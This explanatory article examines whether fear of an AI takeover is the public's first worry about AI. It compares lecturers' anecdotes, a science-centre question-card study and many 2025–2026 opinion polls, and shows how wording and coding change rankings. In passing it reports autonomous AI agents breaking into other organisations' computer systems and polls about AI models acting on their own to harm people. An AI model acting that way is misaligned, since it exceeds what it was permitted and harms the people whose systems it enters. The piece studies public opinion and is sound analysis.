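# Is an AI takeover the public's first worry about AI? The evidence, the contrast with AI researchers, and how researchers respond

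## The claim that people fear an AI takeover first

An AI takeover is a so far hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive power over people against their will. Novelists and film-makers have told such stories for about as long as the word "robot" has existed, and some researchers treat a takeover as a real prospect. People who lecture on AI often report that lay audiences ask about a takeover before anything else. In several large surveys, however, people put other worries ahead of it. Much of the disagreement between the surveys and the lecturers' reports comes from different meanings of "first".

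*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story published by the Los Angeles Times in October 2026, quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Alden, Minnesota. His "No. 1 concern" is the loss of jobs, including his own, and he pictures self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. But he also mentioned "Terminator", the film in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and added, "People relate to that." It is unclear from the story whether he thought of the trucks or the film first, or whether a reporter had just asked him about killer robots.

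A worry can be "first" in three senses: it comes to mind first, it ranks highest when people weigh it against other worries, or most people admit to it when asked, even if they wouldn't have mentioned it unprompted. Theusch worries most about jobs, and he brings up the film to describe how other people feel. If a pollster had asked him outright about AI escaping human control, he might well have agreed that it matters, as about eight in ten adults did in the poll behind the story.

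Each sense needs a different kind of evidence. Open questions, which people answer in their own words and researchers sort afterwards, are the best guide to what comes to mind first. The questions that audiences ask at talks are a rougher guide. Pollsters need list questions, which offer a set of worries to choose from or rate, to learn what ranks highest. In a direct question, the pollster names one danger and asks whether the respondent is concerned about it, so the answers measure what people will admit to. The same person could, without contradiction, name jobs in reply to an open question, put fraud at the top of a list and tell a third pollster that a takeover is frightening.

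Liron Shapira, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, filmed a similar case at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Debating College Students About AI Extinction*, he asked a woman named Christine how likely it was that AI would "take over and disempower humanity" within ten years. She answered that her children might rely on AI too heavily. He then asked whether, in the worst case, they would literally get killed, and she said, "I think so, actually." The exchange comes from the edited opening of the video, so parts of it may be missing, and other people he stopped were harder to persuade (one called the idea absurd). Still, Christine voiced this fear only after he asked about it directly.

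### Takeover and the words around it

Speakers and audiences use three related terms loosely. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power and shut people out. Loss of control is broader and means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, whether or not those systems have seized power. An office has lost control of its old payroll software, for example, if nobody dares switch it off because nobody left knows how to pay the staff without it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A takeover that people later reversed would therefore be a disaster but not an existential one.

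Misuse is harm that people do with AI, as when a fraudster clones a man's voice and phones his grandmother for money. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. If a lorry driver asks a satnav for the shortest route and it sends him down a farm track, the route matches his request but isn't what he wanted. Alignment researchers worry about the same gap in far more capable systems.

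AI researchers work or publish on AI in general, and most do not specialise in its risks. AI safety researchers are a smaller group who work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Most of the people who tell anecdotes about takeover questions belong to the larger group or teach another subject.

### Reports from classrooms, lectures and parties

In 2015, during a Reddit question-and-answer session, a teacher told the physicist Stephen Hawking that classes on AI, machine learning or robotics would always "end up having" what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher used it to argue that the media exaggerate the danger. Hawking agreed about the media but said the real risk was AI's competence rather than malice. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduced some of the exchanges for the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology and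 had Hawking on its advisory board.

A class can "end up" at "Terminator" after starting with a different concern. The students also had help getting there, because Hawking and Elon Musk had signed an open letter about AI earlier that year, and the students who challenged their teacher were the ones who knew the press reports. Hawking's other questioners were not a representative sample of the public either, since they were writing to a man famous for warning about machines that might outstrip or endanger people. Five of the six exchanges that Tegmark reproduced are about such machines, and the other is about unemployment.

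*What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI*, an essay in Scientific American, was written when the field's best-known achievements were still programs that played Go and "Jeopardy!". The researcher, who evolves digital creatures in simulated worlds, reports often coming across "the idea that many people are afraid" of what AI might bring, and finds fear of a "cybernetic takeover" unsurprising given history and the entertainment industry. This is second-hand evidence, because the researcher keeps encountering a belief about other people's fear, much like the one Theusch offered.

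A lecturer on leadership made a different claim in an essay for INSEAD Knowledge, a business-school publication, that was online by August 2024. He wrote that AI "hardly ever fails to come up" when his audiences ask questions, but this doesn't tell us which question about AI they ask. When he listed their worries, he began with jobs, went on to deepfakes, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and ended with machines that become conscious or uncontrollable. He also classed the deepfakes and cyberattacks as "a loss of control". By the definitions above they are misuse, so anyone tallying fears from accounts like his would have to decide which meaning the speaker had in mind.

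The claim is plainest in researchers' accounts of small talk. In the University of Melbourne's *The rise of the machines*, robotics engineer Denny Oetomo said that people at parties often ask researchers "when are the robots taking over?" Michael Wooldridge, an AI professor at Oxford, hears about "Terminator" so regularly that the BBC mentioned it when advertising its interview with him, *Michael Wooldridge on AI and sentient robots*. But in Lab News' *Looking under the hood of AI*, he named jobs first and control second among the fears that the young audience for his Royal Institution Christmas Lectures shares with adults. Perhaps strangers bring up a takeover with AI professors because it is the one thing about the subject that everybody recognises.

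Researchers seldom seem to compare the public's questions with their colleagues' in print. The clearest contrast comes from a reporter who wrote in The Journal, an Irish news site, in 2014 after four well-known roboticists had declined to discuss a robot takeover. The reporter complained that the public does not care about "degrees of freedom" (the independent ways a robot can move) or "state estimation" (working out from sensor readings where a robot is and what it is doing). These are topics roboticists study, not necessarily questions they ask one another.

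Other speakers say their audiences begin with different questions. Argonne National Laboratory's *Makerspaces for Science* reports on a talk at a public library in Darien, Illinois, and highlights questions about robot temper tantrums, laundry and how young people can become experts. *What's the secret to more meaningful conversations about AI?* (Upton, 2026) describes British children who train a model to recognise cats and then immediately ask whether it could protect wildlife or diagnose disease. In the e-Discovery Team's *What People Want To Know About AI* (2026), a blogger who lectures on AI says a list of the public's ten most common questions matches his own experience. The questions cover how AI works, jobs and law, ethics, and "existential" matters, by which he means consciousness and humanity's place. Google's Gemini did the sorting, so the categories deserve little weight. The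 laboratory and the science centres were promoting their own events and had reason to choose cheerful examples, although people who tell "Terminator" stories also choose their examples.

### Who comes, who asks and what the speaker remembers

People who attend a talk on AI risk can have very different views from everyone else. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience beforehand for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match with a second survey afterwards, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent disempowerment, was about 50%. The median among AI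 researchers in a 2023 survey was 5%.

Those two numbers are not strictly comparable. Harvard respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded and choose from ranges, whereas the researchers filled in a blank, and AI advanced for more than two years between the surveys. A better comparison is agreement with a statement that was worded the same way each time, essentially that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in July 2023 and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. This suggests that the Harvard connection explains little of the attendees' concern. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people chose to come to an event with a provocative title. Nearly half of the 89 said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or considered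 themselves experts, and only one had heard nothing.

A lecture's title can prompt questions about takeover as well as attract an audience. Gresham College's *AI Will Be Your Overlord* raises the idea before the speaker begins, although the lecture itself warns against fixating on extreme futures and discusses deepfakes, energy use and badly paid data labellers. News coverage can also prompt the question. In *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, Brumfiel (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on 15 September that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the past week. A researcher who lectured that month probably heard more about extinction than one who had lectured in the spring, and Theusch's remarks appeared only a few weeks later.

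Few people who attend these events get to ask a question. The Harvard event left about 13 minutes for questions from some 180 people, enough for perhaps ten of them, who would be whoever felt bold or keen enough. A question is also an uncertain sign of a worry. Somebody afraid of losing a job may see little point in raising it with a roboticist, and somebody who asks about "Terminator" may be joking. Sometimes editors choose the questions. Caltech Magazine's *The Internet's Biggest Questions About Robots, Answered by Caltech's Aaron Ames* reports that a "Terminator"-type future was among the internet users' questions that *Wired* put to Ames.

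Speakers also remember some questions better than others. None of the researchers here who tell anecdotes about takeover questions says how many questions they were asked in total, or how many were about something else.

### The nearest thing to a count

Nobody appears to have published a count of the questions audiences ask at public talks on AI. The closest substitute comes from Questacon, Australia's national science centre, where visitors to an exhibition on robots and AI could write on a card in response to the prompt "Do you have a question?" They left 10,037 cards between June and October 2019. Bilgin, Kerruish and colleagues (2022), in *Born or Built?*, excluded doodles, jokes and stray remarks, then sorted the remaining 4,658 cards by theme.

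The most common question was "Will robots take over the world?", which appeared on 278 cards. "How do you make a robot?" was second with 190, and the two leading questions about jobs, whether robots will replace human workers and whether they should, had 69 combined. The lecturers are right about the most common question, but the order changes when the questions are grouped by theme. The largest group, 27.2%, asked how robots are made and how they work, and 17.9% asked whether robots can do human things such as dancing or sneezing. Threats to humanity accounted for 12.6% of questions, and robots taking over the world for 9.5%. Bilgin and colleagues add these last two shares to get 22.1%, but the themes overlap (all twenty shares add up to about 146%), so the total may count some cards twice.

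The takeover question leads the list, even though its theme trails, because people word it in much the same way. The 383 cards about taking over the world used only 21 different wordings, an average of about 18 cards per wording, while the 1,097 cards about how robots work used 339, or about three cards per wording. A researcher who answered all of them in person would hear nearly the same takeover question again and again, and might well remember it better than the more varied questions about how robots work.

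The questions on the wall were biased in several ways. Visitors could read one another's cards before writing their own, and the exhibition presented humans and robots as growing alike, which Bilgin and colleagues concede may have encouraged the takeover question. Every day the staff also chose a question with two possible answers for a public vote, a format that suits "Will robots take over the world?" better than "How do robots work?" About 30% of the centre's visitors come in school groups. Visitors wrote the cards in a room full of robots, three years before ChatGPT was released, and 90.9% of the questions mentioned robots, while only 2.4% were about AI.

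A later event had more to do with AI itself. In January and February 2024, 714 British school students questioned 36 scientists online. For I'm Scientist's *AI Zone Report January 2024* (2024), the organisers sorted the follow-up questions into science topics, how scientists work, careers and education, personal matters and the rest, so questions about a takeover weren't counted separately. None of the ten recent questions shown on the I'm a Scientist site is about a takeover, though one student asked whether a sentient AI would respect its maker more than everyone else. Another student asked how AI would get "human like bodies to take over the world", a question listed under I'm Scientist's *Questions with the keyword 'conspiracy theory'*.

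## What people name when asked what worries them about AI

A takeover topped the questions on Questacon's wall, but it ranks low when pollsters ask adults what worries them about AI. When adults answer in their own words, they mention lost skills or unreliable information more often than machines seizing power, and when they rate a list of dangers, they put rogue or superintelligent AI near the bottom. Its exact rank depends a good deal on how the pollsters sorted the answers and what they put on the list. All of these surveys date from June 2026 or earlier, before the surge in fears of extinction that NPR reported that September.

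### In people's own words

The best evidence on which worries adults volunteer comes from *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 5,023 adults between 9 and 15 June 2025. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, ran the survey, and its parent, The Pew Charitable Trusts, paid for most of the work. The centre recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, which gives nearly every American adult a chance of taking part, but the response rate over all the stages of recruitment is only 3%.

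Pew Research Center asked everyone in the survey to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% called them high or very high. In one half of the sample, it asked the 1,515 people who gave those ratings for their main reason. The researchers sorted the replies into groups, and one reply could go into several. The topline results (Pew Research Center, 2025) also show the smaller codes inside each group.

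| Reason for rating the risks as high | Share | Largest codes within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion of human abilities and connections | 27% | People become dependent or lazy, or think less, 22% |
| Less accurate information | 18% | Hard to tell what is real, 11%; misinformation, 6% |
| Human control of AI | 17% | AI taking over, 9%; no control over AI, 8% |
| Crime and other ill use | 11% | |
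| Job loss | 9% | |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | AI is unproven, 6% |
| No answer | 16% | |

About one American adult in ten (17% of 57%, or 9.7%) rated the risks as high and gave human control as a reason. The researchers did not ask the other 43% this question, and most of that group had rated the risks as medium or weren't sure. Some of them may also worry about control, so the share of adults who do could be higher than one in ten. The narrower code, "AI taking over", covers 9% of the 57%, or about 5% of adults.

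The broader figure still overstates the fear of a takeover among the people who answered. Pew Research Center's chapter on these replies, *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, illustrates the worry about control with a man in his sixties who wrote, "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." He added that laws and policies would fall behind the technology, a complaint that could also be made about social media. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, took him to mean control "at a policy level, at a regulatory level" when she discussed his reply on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The host, Rob Wiblin, later described the whole 17% as people concerned about "loss of control of AI".

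People's wording is also a poor guide to what worries them. A schoolteacher in her forties told Pew Research Center that AI is "slowly taking over from us" traits such as curiosity and critical thinking. The researchers sensibly put her with the people worried about lost abilities, but a program that searched the replies for "taking over" would have counted her as afraid of a takeover. Even the 9% may include people who meant that AI is being used in every shop and office.

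Yam told 80,000 Hours that a "notable share" of the replies mentioned "Terminator" or "2001: A Space Odyssey", in which a spaceship's computer turns on the crew. She gave no number, and a film reference may reflect either a specific fear or general unease about clever machines. Among people who rated the risks as high, the share citing "AI taking over" rises from 9% to about 11% if the 16% who gave no answer are excluded.

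Earlier questions may also have influenced the answers. In the order in which Pew Research Center lists its questions, the pollsters had already asked whether people could tell AI-made pictures from human ones, how much control they had over AI in their lives, and how concerned they were that AI would weaken the ability to do things on one's own. The three largest groups of reasons are about weakened abilities, accurate information and control. Jobs do not appear in any of the earlier questions on the list, and only 9% of respondents named them. This may be a coincidence, since these are common worries anyway, but each earlier question could have added a few percentage points to the matching group.

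### When an AI conducts the interview

In April 2026 the polling company YouGov had an AI system interview 1,184 American adults. The system told them to imagine meeting the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies and asked, "What would you want to say to them about AI?" It suggested talking about their feelings, experiences, hopes or concerns. Unlike a survey with a text box, it could then ask follow-up questions based on each person's replies, up to a limit of 12 questions per conversation. YouGov warns that the participants, who had volunteered to chat with an AI interviewer, do not represent the country. YouGov also ran the study itself, and the results help advertise the software, which it uses in one of its products.

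"Long term existential risk" came up in 20% of the interviews, behind everyday uses of AI (63%), the companies' responsibility and trustworthiness (32%), work (29%) and privacy (21%), and slightly ahead of regulation (19%). Unreliable or biased information was the second most common theme. YouGov gives no separate figure for rogue AI. Its existential theme includes AI that escapes human control, but also weapons, shifts in power and any other large-scale harm, so rogue AI presumably came up in fewer than one in five interviews.

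The quotation YouGov chose for this theme shows how loose the theme is. A man aged 55 or over predicted that AI would probably change society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, which an enthusiast might also say. YouGov put a woman who believes AI is already starting to write its own code under regulation, probably because she added that she didn't want Elon Musk or Sam Altman deciding how her government should act. Another analyst could easily have put each quotation under the other theme.

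People who raised existential risk talked about it at length. YouGov counted 1,383 mentions, or nearly six for each interview in which the subject came up, and it had the most negative tone of any theme. But the software chose the follow-up questions, so it may have kept some people on the subject longer than they would have stayed on it themselves. The percentages also cover whole conversations, so they don't show what anyone mentioned first.

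Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, used a similar method on a much larger scale in December 2025. *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. A version of Claude asked them what they would like AI to do for them, and later whether it might develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude also sorted the answers, which contained 2.3 concerns per person on average. The most common concern was unreliability (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and human autonomy (21.9%).

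In Anthropic's study, existential risk came last of the 13 main categories of concern, at 6.7%. More people, 11.7%, were concerned that AI is too restricted. The participants don't represent the public well, because they had found AI useful enough to keep using it and an Anthropic product interviewed them. Anthropic notes that the interview began by asking about hopes and that people may have put less effort into the later questions.

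YouGov's 20% and Anthropic's 6.7% differ partly because they asked different people different questions, and partly because they sorted the answers differently. YouGov put weapons in the same theme as rogue AI, while Anthropic put them under malicious use, a category that also included hacking and scams and covered 13.0% of people. If Anthropic had merged malicious use with existential risk, the combined category would have covered between 13.0% of people (if everyone who mentioned existential risk had also mentioned malicious use) and 19.7% (if nobody had mentioned both). It would have ranked between fourth and eighth instead of last.

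Some worries about loss of control, in the broad sense, also fall outside the existential category. Anthropic counted worries about AI making decisions without oversight under autonomy, along with worries about people becoming passive and companies forcing AI on them. The fear that nobody will be able to overrule an AI system could therefore be counted in the third-largest category or the smallest.

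### Choosing worries from a list

The largest list survey is the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), the first of a planned series. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over through its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, flagged every one that concerned them personally, and then rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who chose one of the top four points, "somewhat worried" or stronger, as worried.

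On that measure, 64% were worried about job loss, 56% about becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. No other harm worried a majority. Anthropic reports that people cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Rogue AI came last of the 20 harms, at 27%, according to a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*.

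Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in how people see its dangers, although a company hoping to reassure people would be unlikely to report that only 15% of them trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology. The more serious limitation is that someone slightly uneasy about job loss counts as much as someone who lies awake over it. Anthropic's ranking therefore shows how many people share each worry, not which worry each person puts first. Rogue AI came last, at 27%, but if all of those people considered it their greatest fear, it might well come first in a survey that allowed only one answer. That is unlikely, but the published percentages can't rule it out.

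When Anthropic asked about hopes, it limited people to three choices from a list of 17. It set no such limit on fears, and it warns readers not to compare the two sets of percentages. A limit of three on fears would have forced people to choose between, say, surveillance and rogue AI, and the result would have been closer to a ranking of what matters most.

Anthropic describes the most common worries as near-term and concrete, with precedents in older technologies such as factory automation and social media. But people had not necessarily experienced these harms themselves. Of those worried about depending on AI, only about a fifth said they would feel significant disruption if it became unavailable tomorrow. Among the Claude users in the interview study, 18% talked about AI displacing workers, but only 4% spoke from experience. The fact that nobody has experienced an AI takeover is therefore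 not enough to explain why it ranks low among people's worries. Familiarity with precedents such as factory closures may also make other worries more common.

A smaller study included two different versions of losing control. *Study Report* describes how 403 Americans rated 16 concerns in October 2025. Travis M. wrote it for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, which recruited the participants through its own platform, Positly, and seems to have paid for the study itself. Participants saw the concerns one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

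Misinformation ranked first on average, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job loss. Gradually handing decisions over to AI systems, which is loss of control without a takeover, came seventh. Superintelligence, which the study defined as an AI that far surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, came 13th. Travis M. found that the top three concerns ranked clearly above the bottom 12, so people in this sample were more worried about misinformation than about superintelligence. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. For example, superintelligence ranked just below people passing off AI work as their own, and a second sample might easily reverse that order.

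Even the low-ranked items, except the suffering of AI systems, averaged above 2, the point labelled "somewhat concerned". Participants who worried a lot about one item, such as scams, tended to worry a lot about others, such as superintelligence. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Travis M. infers that people have a general level of concern about AI, which accounted for about half the variation in their answers.

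The study also tested whether scarier descriptions would raise the ratings. About half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the others also read a longer account with examples. The longer account of superintelligence ended with the possible extinction of all life on Earth. Average concern across the 16 items was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer accounts, a difference Travis M. could not distinguish from chance. The effect on any single item could have been larger.

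### How the list and the sorting change the order

People can't choose a worry that isn't on the list. Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns did not include losing the ability to think for oneself, which came first among the reasons people gave Pew's researchers and second in the Anthropic Public Record. The nearest items were unhealthy dependence on AI companions and students submitting AI-written essays. Travis M. names four other missing concerns that became more prominent during the study: a stock-market bubble, damage to communities near data centres, the centres' energy and water use, and children's access to unsuitable material.

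The wording of an item can also affect how many people choose it. The Decoder describes the last-placed harm in the Anthropic Public Record as a rogue AI destroying civilisation. If respondents saw wording that strong, someone who expects AI systems to become impossible to correct, but not to destroy civilisation, might not have chosen it. Misinformation is a much broader category, covering everything from a faked video of a president to a chatbot's invented quotation. The gap between the two might be smaller if the list instead offered "AI that people can no longer control" and "AI-generated videos of politicians".

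When a survey lets people pick only three worries, splitting one worry into two items can lower its rank. The people who share that worry divide their picks between the two items, and both can finish below a worry that fewer people share. A pollster who lists deepfakes, false news and chatbot errors separately could unintentionally push misinformation out of first place. Splitting a worry doesn't have this effect when people rate every item separately.

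When a survey asks an open question, researchers choose the categories after collecting the replies. If Pew Research Center had published only its individual codes, people becoming dependent or lazy would still lead with 22%, but "AI taking over" would be level with job loss and only two points behind both crime and the difficulty of telling what is real. A different grouping could also have put another concern first. Pew put fakes in general under accurate information, but it illustrated misuse with a man's fear that criminals would fake people's voices. If it had grouped fakes and misinformation with crime, the combined group could have reached 28% (11 + 11 + 6), one point above lost abilities, as long as no reply fell under more than one of those codes.

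Answers also depend on whether a question is about society or about the respondent. Before they saw the 16 concerns, 55% of Clearer Thinking's participants reported high concern about AI's effects on society, but only 35% reported high concern about its effects on their own lives. Travis M. found that 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, while 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. Pew asked about risks to society, which suits a danger that would affect everyone at once. The Anthropic Public Record asked which harms concerned people personally, and some respondents may have taken that as a question about their own jobs and savings.

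The share of people who name job loss as a worry can depend heavily on how a survey asks. In June 2025 only 9% of the Americans who rated AI's risks as high volunteered it as a reason. A few months later it was the top concern in the Anthropic Public Record, at 64%. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* reports that 71% of adults asked directly in June 2026 expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Expecting job losses isn't the same as worrying about them, and the three surveys put their questions to different groups. Even so, the 9% didn't show that hardly anyone cared about jobs, and the 5% of adults who volunteered a takeover in the June 2025 survey could be just as misleading about how many people fear one.

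## How many people say they fear a takeover when asked directly

In June 2025, about one American adult in twenty told Pew Research Center, unprompted, that AI might take over. When pollsters name the danger themselves, most people say it concerns them. In American polls from September 2026, roughly six to eight in ten accepted some version of it. But the pollsters asked quite different questions, none of them simply about a takeover. One pollster asked about human survival, another about AI models acting on their own, and a third about what the government should prioritise.

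### The polls of autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

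The news site Politico had the London firm Public First ask 2,064 adults online, from 13 to 15 September, how big the risk is that AI will destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one, and 22% a very small risk or none. The first three groups add up to 63%, which Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, rounds up to "about two thirds".

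Respondents who answered "moderate" make up a large part of Politico's total, which falls to 37% without them. A moderate risk of extinction might mean one chance in three to one respondent and one in a thousand to another. It is also unclear what the most alarmed 17% believe. The Blaze reports that they are almost certain AI will destroy humanity, while Landymore writes that they are almost certain it could.

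CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models "will act on their own to harm people". YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for the poll on 16–18 September. The question is closer to asking about a takeover than Quinnipiac's, because it rules out a human culprit, but it also covers much smaller harms, such as an AI assistant emptying somebody's bank account without instructions.

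About eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, that it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. The interviews took place from 24 to 28 September (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). This is the highest of the figures, but it is the weakest evidence of fear because people can want a safeguard without expecting to need it. About as many people wanted the government to make protecting the workforce a priority, according to the Los Angeles Times story.

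Reuters and Ipsos also got 73%, but for a different question. In their four-day online poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, that share worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Anyone who worries about fraud or unemployment could agree with that, so the result doesn't confirm Quinnipiac's.

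All five American polls took place within 16 days, while the danger was in the news. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. The same questions might well have produced lower figures in the spring.

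In a Russian online poll held from 3 to 6 November, the popular-science site Naked Science and the polling company Russian Field asked 1,800 adults whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called them definitely justified and 41% rather justified, while 31% thought them exaggerated and 10% found it hard to say. The newspaper describes the first two groups as more than 60%, but they add up to 59%. The question was about loss of control rather than a takeover specifically.

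### Why direct questions produce high figures

When a question describes a danger, respondents don't have to think of it themselves, only decide whether they can dismiss it. In September 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, giving biological, chemical, radioactive and nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users as examples. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, 63% answered yes, 17% answered no and 20% were unsure. Those who answered no were ruling out every dangerous use of AI, including the examples they had just been given.

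Quinnipiac's wording is also hard to disagree with. It refers to "future" systems without giving a date, and to a threat that "could potentially" exist. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still be somewhat concerned that it is possible.

People also find it easier to agree than to disagree, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,446 adults in August 2025, majorities agreed with several warnings about AI. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 71% were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, and 67% expected unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The radio station WIBC adds that 77% feared political chaos. If about 70% of people agree with every warning, the same result for one of them doesn't show that it worries people more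 than the others.

But acquiescence can't be the whole explanation. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. People do reject gloomy statements about AI that they think are mistaken. The Russian pollsters gave respondents an easy way to call the fears exaggerated, and a majority still said they were justified.

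Large shares of people also say they fear other things when asked. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which 1,221 adults answered in April 2026, included questions specifically about AI for the first time. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, 61.1% were afraid or very afraid of corrupt government officials and 58% of American involvement in another world war. The top ten included two fears about AI, neither of them about a takeover. Harm to the political process ranked third, at 51.9%, and harm to the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%.

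The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out that people might use it to say how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. A calm person who puts the chance at one in a million could truthfully answer "very concerned" because extinction would be so bad. Rethink Priorities therefore asked separately about likelihood and everyday worry in its April 2023 survey of 2,444 American adults, which partly replicated a recent YouGov survey. In the table, the first two rows are YouGov's results and the other four are Rethink Priorities' estimates.

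| What American adults said in 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race | 46% |
| AI is very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction (no time limit) | 44% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% |
| Worry "a lot" or more in daily life about AI's negative effects | Under 10% |
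| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |

The two organisations used different samples and answer scales, which could explain some of the drop between the second and third rows. The drop from 22% to 9% comes from the time limit, because Rethink Priorities asked the same sample both questions and changed nothing else. A pollster in 2023 could have accurately reported almost any figure between 4% and 46%, depending on which question they asked about AI and extinction, or at least about AI's harmful effects.

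Some people who take extinction seriously may also understate their belief when asked directly, even in an online survey, because they don't want to seem irrational. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked people how many other Americans they thought would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said so themselves. Rethink Priorities took this as a possible sign that people had understated their own belief, but respondents may instead have overestimated how many others held it.

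### Concern that costs nothing

People can say they are concerned about AI without doing anything about it. *The Argument*, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Exactly 25% thought extinction likely but didn't list AI, so only about 2% both thought extinction likely and listed AI.

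The headline on Jain's piece goes too far in claiming that these voters "don't care". With only two choices, a voter who can't pay the rent may reasonably pick prices and health care, and a voter who believes that no politician can do anything about AI has little reason to pick it. But the figures suggest that the belief in extinction people express to pollsters affects their priorities much less than one might expect.

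The September polls found a similar pattern. Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted to pause its development, so at least 15% of adults saw such a risk and did not support a pause. CBS News found that most Americans worried about models acting on their own, and that most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

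However, people often remained concerned when pollsters mentioned a trade-off. Quinnipiac University found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose between safe, responsible development and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. These trade-offs are easy to accept because they would mainly affect companies or the country, and no respondent had to give up a job or a favourite app. Still, the answers make it harder to dismiss the concern as a reflex.

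### Choosing between misuse and autonomous AI

Quinnipiac asked people which of two threats worried them more, so they couldn't answer that they were concerned about everything. 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

Even if everyone who chose autonomous agents as the greater concern was also among the 73% concerned about human survival, at least 40 of those 73 percentage points must come from people who did not choose them. More than half of the people concerned about survival therefore did not put autonomous AI first, even though misuse was the only other risk offered. Some of them may not have been thinking of a takeover at all. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would say that AI threatens human survival, and would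 then choose misuse as the greater concern.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm". The forced choice shows that more people put misuse first, but not how much more they worry about it. Someone who fears misuse only slightly more than autonomous AI counts the same in the 52% as someone who thinks autonomous AI is nonsense.

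The ranking looks reliable, because CBS News and YouGov also found more people worried about misuse than about models acting on their own. The 33% figure is less reliable as a measure of how many people fear a takeover more than misuse. "Autonomous AI agents" were in the news that month because some had broken into other organisations' computer systems during the summer, so a respondent could have chosen them out of fear of another break-in rather than a takeover.

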